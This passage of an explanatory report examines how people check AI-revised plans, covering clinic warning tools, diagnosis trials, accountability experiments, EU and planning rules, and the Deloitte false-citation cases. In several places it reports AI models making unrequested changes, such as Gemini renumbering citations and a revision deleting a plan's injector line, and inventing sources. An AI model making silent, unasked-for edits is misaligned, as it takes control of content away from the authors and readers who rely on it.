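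| The model only comments | Whether each comment is right, how to fix the problem, and what the comments missed |

If the teacher asks only for comments on the school-trip plan, the model might return a question about how staff would call an ambulance from the reserve and a note that the timetable is hard to follow. The plan itself would not change, so the instruction to check packed lunches would still contain "must", and Mr Osei would still have the second injector.

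Commenting on a plan and rewriting it differ most in their effects when the author is in a hurry. A teacher who ignores comments on a school trip plan still uses the plan they wrote, including its clumsy timetable, while one who prints an unread rewrite also adopts every unflagged change the model made.

Suggesting separate edits falls between commenting on a plan and rewriting it. The author decides on each edit, but the model has already chosen the words, and accepting them takes one click. The students who reviewed suggestions for their own proposals worked this way, and they accepted most of the flawed suggestions.

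### Comments on peer reviews

In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) tested AI-generated comments on peer reviews at ICLR 2025, a large AI conference. An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 posted comments on it, usually three or four. The comments addressed vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. The system could not change the review, and reviewers were free to ignore the comments.

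The researchers randomly chose which reviews would get comments. Reviewers updated 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that got them, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the effect of the comments, since it leaves out 3,521 reviews that the researchers had selected but that got no comments, mostly because they were already good. If nobody updated any of those, the 26.6% falls to 22.4%, which is still more than twice the control rate.

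Reviewers acted on only about 18% of the comments. Those who updated their reviews made them 80 words longer on average. Two AI researchers compared 100 pairs of old and new reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the new one 89% of the time. But all 100 pairs came from reviewers who had acted on more than 60% of their comments, so the result shows what happens when people act on comments and is weak evidence about the average reviewer.

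Reviewers sometimes had to work out what they meant to respond to a comment. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of open models. After being shown a table of Llama 2 results and asked whether it answered the question, the reviewer asked about Llama 3 and named a dataset.

Another comment supplied two questions for the paper's authors, and the reviewer pasted them into the review word for word. A comment that includes replacement text leaves the reader about as little to think about as a rewrite does. Someone who wants comments on a plan should therefore ask the model to point out problems and raise questions without suggesting new wording.

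### Warnings in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship, see most of the patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officers' notes as they work, but the officers make every decision. Each time an officer finishes a field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the tool shows a green tick, a yellow bell that the officer can open or ignore, or a red warning that the officer must acknowledge before going on.

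Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer named Njeri who listened to an infant's chest and heard a whoosh, a possible sign of a heart defect. She says she would normally have missed it, and credits AI Consult. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, where Penda had given the tool to a random half of the clinicians. Physicians checked a sample of the records for errors without knowing which group each visit came from. The published results imply roughly these error rates for the main study period.

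| Visits with an error in | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult |
| --- | --- | --- |
| History and examination | 28% | 19% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% |

The physicians judged only what the clinicians had written down, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in the records rather than the care. Pairs of physicians agreed only modestly more often than chance on whether a visit contained an error, although random disagreement would tend to hide a real benefit. OpenAI funded the study, chose the physicians and took part in the analysis.

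Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues looked harder for a benefit to patients in a randomised trial published in 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They analysed results for 9,347 patients seen by 103 clinical officers. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the AI tool and 2.0% of the others. When the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but neither result shows a clear effect. However, the odds that experts considered a treatment plan appropriate were 1.7 times as high with the tool.

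Treatment failure was so rare that the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Many of the errors AI Consult prevents may also make little difference within two weeks. In the earlier study, physicians found treatment errors in about half of all visits, yet more than 95% of the patients who answered the follow-up call said they felt better.

### Comments that people ignore

Penda's first version of AI Consult gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The second version ran automatically, but at first about 35–40% of visits still ended with a red warning unresolved, similar to the rate among clinicians whose warnings the software recorded but never displayed.

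Penda then appointed a champion in each clinic, coached individuals and told clinicians how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits with unresolved warnings fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other group. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, which could be chance, and 12.7% afterwards. Penda had also fixed slow responses by then, so the coaching may not explain all of the improvement. Ranking clinicians by unresolved warnings also rewards them for clearing warnings even when the tool is wrong.

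In the 2026 trial, where nobody added incentives, experts examined 1,000 red warnings and what the officers did about them.

| | Share of warnings |
| --- | --- |
| Officer followed the advice fully | 19.5% |
| Officer followed it partly | 57.3% |
| Officer did not follow it | 23.2% |
| Advice at least mostly safe and appropriate | 91.8% |
| Advice unsafe or inappropriate to some degree | 4.2% |

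The experts considered the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Since so little of the advice was bad, most of these must have been cases where officers failed to make full use of good advice. Commenting may therefore replace some over-reliance with under-reliance. This is often preferable when the plan was already sound, because ignoring a comment leaves it no worse, but it is worse when the plan has a dangerous gap.

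Ignoring a warning can have serious consequences. During the first month of the earlier study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had produced several red warnings recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw the warnings.

### Comments that are wrong, missing or slow

One Penda clinician complained that the tool gave red warnings about injections even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. The clinician knew the warnings were wrong, but a new teacher might not recognise a wrong comment on a plan and might change a good instruction because of it.

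Missing comments are harder to guard against. When AI Consult's final rating of a treatment was green, the physicians still found a treatment error in about a third of visits. A plan returned with no comments may likewise have serious faults. Authors may stop looking at the parts the model didn't comment on, as the British breast-screening readers seem to have done when AI prompts missed a cancer.

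Comments also take time to act on. In the earlier Penda study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. It took about 14 visits to avoid one treatment error, so the cost was roughly:

14 × 3.4 ≈ 48 minutes per treatment error avoided

That much time is easier to justify for a dangerous prescription than for a trivial one, though the same minutes also prevented other kinds of error. The trial found a median of 11 minutes in both groups, perhaps because officers were under less pressure to act on the warnings.

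The timing of a comment also matters. Penda first tried giving feedback when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then clinicians had often explained the next steps and felt awkward about reversing them. Similarly, a teacher should ask for comments before sending the plan to parents.

### Who should go first?

An author who asks for comments has already formed her own view, which should protect her from simply adopting the model's. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this by having 70 doctors diagnose written cases based on real patients. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, while the other answered first, then saw the AI's analysis and could change their answers.

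Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, a difference that could be due to chance. The second group had scored 75% before seeing the AI's output. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors scored significantly higher when the AI went first, by about 9 points.

This counts against a rule that people should always go first. However, the AI alone scored about 90%, so anything that drew doctors towards its answers was likely to help them. Its advice also contained no planted errors. In Leila's case, the teacher has more information about the allergy than the model does, so being drawn towards the model's version could do harm.

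Having the AI comment after a professional has made a plan is not completely safe either. After seeing the AI's analysis, doctors improved their diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases but made them worse in 12.

The doctors also influenced the AI, even though it was instructed to disregard their answers. In a sample of 58 cases, its list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's first ideas in 48% of the cases where it had seen them, and in 3% of those where it worked independently. A model that comments on a finished plan may similarly accept the author's assumptions. One way to avoid this is to ask the model, in a separate conversation, what any plan for a trip with a severely allergic child should cover, and then compare its list with the plan.

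The evidence about writing is less direct. The experiments with edited abstracts and political paragraphs both suggest that whoever writes the first full version has a lasting influence. But neither compared the finished plans of people who started alone with those of people who started from AI text.

### Scientists who reviewed each revision

A group of experts with plenty of time can start from an AI draft and still change it thoroughly. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) describes how 13 climate scientists wrote a report on the stability of a major system of Atlantic currents. Google's Gemini wrote the first draft. The scientists could edit the text themselves or highlight a passage and tell Gemini what was wrong with it. They accepted, rejected or reworked the revisions it proposed, and went through 104 versions in about 46 hours of combined work.

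Gemini produced about 80% of the revisions, but only about 25% of their content was credited to the AI, because the scientists often told it what to write. Gemini estimated the 25% itself, and nobody has validated the figure.

Of the sentences in the final report, 58.3% had no counterpart in the AI's draft. The final report had counterparts for 94% of the draft's sentences, but this measure counts a sentence as kept if its theme survives, even if the scientists changed the claim. The draft stated that scientists had reached a consensus that the currents were weakening, while the final report says only that they may have weakened. The draft also assigned medium confidence to the claim that people had caused a long-term decline, and the scientists changed this to low.

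Even under this supervision, Gemini made changes nobody had requested. When one scientist supplied the text for a section and asked for it in paragraphs, Gemini also renumbered the citations throughout the document.

The scientists, who also co-wrote the paper, guessed that the work would normally take 100 to 200 hours, and no comparison group worked without AI. Four of the 13 agreed that the AI's draft had anchored their thinking, three disagreed and six were neutral. This is weak evidence either way, because people are poor judges of their own anchoring. A teacher with ten minutes and no co-authors would probably correct much less of an AI's draft.

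### Which parts to hand over

Authors can have the model comment on some parts of a plan and rewrite others. The 13 Pakistani teachers interviewed by Farooq and colleagues drafted the learning objectives in their lesson plans themselves, but ten of them still used AI for that part. They limited it to formatting, suggesting ideas or checking wording, so they used the model much as a commenter.

Farooq and colleagues describe "standard-anchored delegation", in which a teacher hands over part of a task when an outside standard, such as a textbook or marking scheme, defines a correct result and the teacher can check the model's work against it. One teacher asked AI for a twelve-question test and found that only three or four questions matched the textbook. He kept using AI for tests because he could catch such mistakes.

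Checking also takes knowledge and time. Another teacher failed twice to teach an unfamiliar topic with AI support, then succeeded after going back to the textbook. That teacher now reads the textbook before using AI. Teachers in government schools, some with classes of 50 to 70 pupils, had less support for checking than those in private schools.

Several government-school teachers refused to let AI mark quizzes, even though the quizzes had answer keys, because they expected pupils to look for signs of the teacher's own effort.

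The school trip's timetable is a good part for the model to rewrite, since the teacher can check all the times against the old version and the coach booking. The allergy and emergency arrangements depend on what the teacher knows about Leila, her bag and Mr Osei, so the model should only comment on those. It is safest to paste in the two parts separately, because a model given the whole plan may tidy the allergy instructions while fixing the timetable.

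## Does making a named person responsible work?

Naming a responsible person settles who must answer for a plan, but there is little evidence that it makes that person check the plan. In experiments, people who felt more accountable said they were less complacent about AI text, but it isn't clear that they caught more errors. Professional rules mostly require a declaration of responsibility and leave the checking to whoever signs it.

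Many schools have the head teacher approve trips. If the teacher hands in the revised plan and the head signs it, Leila's parents know whom to ask about the second injector. But the head may have signed because the teacher knows the class, while the teacher relied on the head to catch anything serious. In that case, both are responsible for a revision that neither has compared with the original.

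### Does accountability make people check?

Airline pilots already have strong reasons to be careful. Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable for their performance in simulated flights, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more often. However, the researchers made this comparison afterwards, and it may only show that careful pilots both check more and feel more responsible.

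In *When humans stop thinking* (2026), Le and Kunz tested accountability with AI-generated texts in six experiments on 1,370 people. In one experiment, participants played staff at a marketing agency and reviewed four posts for a clothes shop. Two posts contradicted the client's instructions. One said the shop was open 24 hours a day, and the other promised free shipping on every order, although the client offered it only on orders over $50.

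Some participants read that they must verify everything thoroughly, submit the posts to a manager and justify their decisions. Others read that basic checks were enough and that no manager would review the posts. The experiment therefore changed both accountability and the instructions for checking. Even so, the two groups felt almost equally accountable (6.07 and 5.63 on a seven-point scale).

Le and Kunz conclude that low accountability makes people complacent and therefore more likely to accept errors. But their analysis uses how accountable people said they felt, not the instructions they were randomly assigned. It also splits the effect into the part that runs through self-reported complacency and the rest, and only the complacency part was significant. Adding the two parts gives a rough total effect for each false claim in the first three experiments.

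| False claim in the AI text | Change in the odds of accepting it, per point less accountable |
| --- | --- |
| The shop is open 24 hours a day | +19% |
| Shipping is free on all orders | −13% |
| Customers liked the colour options | +3% |
| An online-only car deal is also valid in the showroom | +21% |

If feeling accountable made people catch errors, all four figures should be clearly positive. Most are small, and one points the wrong way.

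The later experiments are more useful as hints about when accountability fails. The link between feeling unaccountable and being complacent was strongest when people had a complicated procedure to follow and several other urgent tasks. In another experiment, complacent people were less willing than others to check the AI's work when they were part of a team, but not when they worked alone. This is somewhat surprising, because the team members had also read that their errors could disrupt everyone else's work, which should have given them a reason to check.

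The last experiment compared accountability for results with accountability for following procedure. Participants handled a warranty claim for a television. The diagnostic report pointed to a possible defect inside the set, but the AI's letter attributed the fault to the customer's power supply. Complacent people were more inclined to accept the letter if they expected to be judged on procedure, but not if they expected to be judged on the result.

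This doesn't show that judging people on results reduces errors overall, because the two groups were about equally inclined to accept the letter at an average level of complacency. Judging people on results also suits plans less well, because plans seldom provide the immediate feedback that, together with payment, helped Shaw and Nave's participants.

Accountability can push people towards the wrong answer. *Making raters more accountable for their performance ratings* describes Philip Tetlock's finding that people tend to shift towards the views of whoever will judge them when they know those views, and think harder when they don't. A teacher who knows that the head likes crisp, professional documents may therefore be less willing to restore a clumsy but necessary sentence.

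Using AI may also weaken the feeling of responsibility. In *Delegated Minds* (Rose, Coors and Weinmann, 2026), 138 people completed a writing task either by hand or with a GPT-based assistant. Those with the assistant felt less ownership of the text, which accounted statistically for their feeling less responsible for it. The experiment did not measure whether people checked the text. But if the pilots' result holds for writing, a signature would matter less than whether the signer still feels that the plan is theirs.

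### What do the rules ask for?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act names automation bias and requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can stay alert to it and can disregard or reverse the output. The high-risk category includes some uses in recruitment and education, such as marking students' work, but would not normally include polishing the wording of a trip plan.

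Article 14 doesn't yet apply even to those uses. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for many high-risk systems. The date for uses in employment and education moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

Article 50(4) is closer to the problem of revised plans. It covers text that an organisation publishes to inform people about matters of public interest. If AI generated or manipulated the text, the organisation must say so, unless the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. According to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, and the European Commission has published guidelines on them.

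A council that publishes an AI-revised flood plan could therefore omit the disclosure if an official reviews it and the council takes editorial responsibility. That is reasonable if the official reads the plan properly. But the article itself doesn't set a minimum time for the review or require a comparison with the old plan. Without a disclosure, residents also have less reason to ask what the official did.

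Article 50(2) separately requires suppliers to put machine-readable marks on AI output. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for systems on the market before August. A mark showing that software produced a text can't show whether anybody checked the text.

The Planning Inspectorate's *Use of artificial intelligence in casework evidence* applies to planning appeals, applications and examinations in England and Wales. Anyone who has intentionally used AI to draft or substantially rewrite a submission must say so, explain what they used it for, describe their checks and take responsibility for accuracy. Improper use could count as unreasonable behaviour, for which they may have to pay costs.

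The guidance exempts spellchecking, grammar suggestions and formatting, which keeps the rule workable. But a grammar edit can also change the meaning, as Claude Haiku's did in the essay on self-driving cars.

Two other requirements seem more likely to improve checking than the declaration itself. In large cases with several experts, each expert who used AI must make a separate declaration, because a single one for the whole case is unlikely to be informative enough. A planning authority that uses AI to summarise documents must also send the originals, since the summary may omit something that matters to the decision.

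Inspectors can also ask about AI use. Duck (2026), in *What impact is AI having on planning systems?*, reports that the inspector examining H2 Teesside, a proposed hydrogen plant, wrote to all parties asking whether they had used AI in their submissions. Duck writes that a declaration must identify the tool, but the current guidance doesn't list this requirement. For infrastructure applications, a professional who leaves out the declaration now risks having the submission rejected, according to TLT's *Infrastructure planning blog 41*.

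It is hard to know how many people comply. The Planning Inspectorate reported in *FOI 2024046 use of AI in applications* (2024), its reply to an October 2024 information request, that it had recorded no declared uses of AI in applications for construction consent since January. The guidance was only about a month old, so this record mostly covers the period before the rule.

RICS, the surveyors' professional body, has a standard called *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (2025), which took effect on 9 March 2026 and applies to members and regulated firms worldwide. Its main provisions include governance and risk management, and firms must adopt clear policies on matters such as data use. According to RICS's *Responsible use of AI elevates surveyors' professional judgement*, surveyors must use their judgement to frame the work before the AI starts, and must take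 responsibility for the result. Framing the work first is a good idea for any plan, since it gives the author something to compare the output with.

Academic publishers have a similar rule for authors. Nair, writing for Enago, a company that sells editing services to researchers, reports that major publishers allow AI for improving language but hold authors accountable for every word, figure and citation. Editors increasingly treat "ChatGPT wrote it" as evidence of poor oversight rather than as an excuse. The rule establishes who is to blame, but an author can sign a statement accepting responsibility without having checked the work.

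### False sources in official reports

In May 2025, Newfoundland and Labrador released a ten-year staffing plan for its health service, which the consulting firm Deloitte had written for about C$1.6 million. The Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Provincial Government Releases Health Human Resources Plan* (2025) describes forecasts for 21 occupations and more than 100 recommendations.

That November, The Independent, a news outlet in the province, reported in *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* that it had found at least four citations to research that did not, or appeared not to, exist. According to Fortune (2025), the plan used made-up papers to draw conclusions about cost-effectiveness and credited real researchers with papers they hadn't worked on. CTV News' *N.L. government pledges strict review on AI use after more false citations* reports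 that no journal ever published one of the cited studies, which compared the costs and benefits of recruiting health workers locally and overseas.

Deloitte acknowledged that the citations were wrong but stood by the plan, and the province asked it to check its work, according to Global News' *Deloitte report for Newfoundland government found to have apparently false citations*. The government also promised a strict review of AI use. In a public reply with no individual's name on it, Deloitte said it was "fully responsible for the quality of our work", as quoted in The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*.

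The Independent first called the errors likely AI-generated and later said AI had generated them. Either way, Deloitte was answerable from the start, with a large contract and its reputation at stake, yet it still let the false citations through, and the health department published them. Deloitte may be right that its recommendations are sound, but a reader can't tell which of them relied on papers that don't exist.

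It was the province's second such case in a few months. In September, Radio-Canada had reported false citations in the Education Accord, a major report on the province's schools. Firstpost's *After Australia, Deloitte's AI scandal in Canada* notes that Deloitte's Australian arm had faced criticism weeks before the Canadian case for a study containing AI-generated citations.

These cases don't show how often making a named person responsible fails, because the plans that somebody checked properly didn't make the news. They also don't involve silent changes to an existing plan. A false citation is relatively easy to expose, since anyone can search for the paper. A reporter would have no way of noticing that a revision had removed the condition "only if two staff are on shift" from a care plan.

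Court filings are another reason to doubt that a signature is enough. Lawyers answer to the court for what they file, yet by June 2026 the barrister Matthew Lee had recorded more than 66 confirmed or suspected cases of AI-invented citations in British courts and tribunals, according to Duck.

In Canada, some experts put part of the responsibility on the client, saying that governments should change how they oversee contracts to ensure they are paying for authentic research (Medicine Hat News, 2025). One of them, Shepherd of Carleton University, said that a federal employee who handed in work based on false evidence "would be up for reprimand at the very least".

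### Who takes the blame?

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame often falls on a person who had little control over what went wrong. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. The nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation that chose it.

Making a named person responsible could increase the risk that they spoil a sound revision, which is one of the drawbacks to weigh when deciding whether a check is worthwhile. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility* (2022) gives some support to this concern. When a system is much more capable than its users, outside observers such as managers may overestimate how much the users contributed. They may then blame a user for a bad result even though the user was right to trust the system. Users who feel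 they contribute too little may also interfere more than they should and make the result worse.

Elish's argument fits a head who signs a plan better than a teacher who signs one. The teacher has a good deal of control, because they have the old plan, know Leila and can refuse the revision. The head is much closer to a crumple zone. If eleven neatly formatted trip plans arrive on a Friday afternoon with no changes marked, the head can do little except trust the teachers or delay the trips.

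In that case, the main failure lies with whoever arranged the work. Tate and Yang make this argument in *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, about organisations where some staff generate documents and experts approve them. The person who wrote an advanced draft used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%. They say AI has reversed that split. Generating a 50-page report takes 15 to 30 minutes, and reviewers who can't keep up sometimes "let it go".

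The arithmetic shows how quickly reviewing becomes impossible. At 500 words a page and 250 words a minute, reading 50 pages once takes 100 minutes, without checking a single claim:

50 × 500 / 250 = 100 minutes

If one person produced such a report every half hour, it would take more than three people just to read them all. An employer who assigns only one reviewer has in effect decided that most of the text will go unread, even if the reviewer signs off on every report.

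Tate and Yang base their account on a panel discussion and conversations with organisations, so the 80% and 20% figures are impressions rather than measurements. They also warn that if overworked experts eventually leave, their replacements may be junior staff who trust AI text more and approve it faster, and the organisation could mistake the faster approvals for an improvement.

A professional who had time to read a document but signed it without opening it is responsible for that choice. But if the employer knew that nobody had enough time to read it, reprimanding the person who signed will leave the next reviewer just as short of time.

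### What does a responsible person need?

The cases and experiments suggest that making a named person responsible depends on four conditions to work, though nobody seems to have tested them together. The person needs enough time to check the revised plan, the authority to reject it, access to the original, and enough understanding to defend the revision without help.

A head with ten minutes can't study eleven trip plans in full, but could read the medical and emergency arrangements in each. The school could also, at no extra expense, require plans a week earlier to leave time to fix what the head finds.

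A reviewer's authority to reject a plan depends on what happens when they use it. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* argues that the organisation around a reviewer shapes how far they can exercise judgement. If the head receives the plan when the coach is already waiting outside, rejecting it means disappointing thirty children, so the head is unlikely to reject it over the word "should". A reviewer who has never sent anything back may have excellent colleagues, or may not feel able to reject their work.

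A head who sees only the revision can't tell what it left out, so they need access to the original. The Planning Inspectorate's rule about summaries would work well here. Whoever submits a revised plan should attach the old one, preferably with the changes marked.

It also helps to make each person responsible for the part of the plan they know about. Mr Osei could confirm the line about the injector, and the teacher could confirm the lunch checks, much as each expert in a planning case makes a separate declaration. This would have exposed the deletion, because Mr Osei would have looked for his line and found it missing.

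ComplexDiscovery's *The great prompter has a plan for everything* proposes a test for the last condition. Before approving a plan, a manager asks its author to defend the three riskiest assumptions with the document closed. The manager can also change one fact, such as a date or the size of the team, and see whether the author can work out what follows. The test comes from an industry website and has not been backed by an experiment, but it takes little effort, and a person who merely requested the plan would probably struggle with it.

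The test has a weakness when a model has revised the author's own plan. The teacher will remember deciding who has the second injector, so they will say "Mr Osei" at once and explain exactly why. That answer is correct but no longer in the plan, so the head has to open the document again and look for it.
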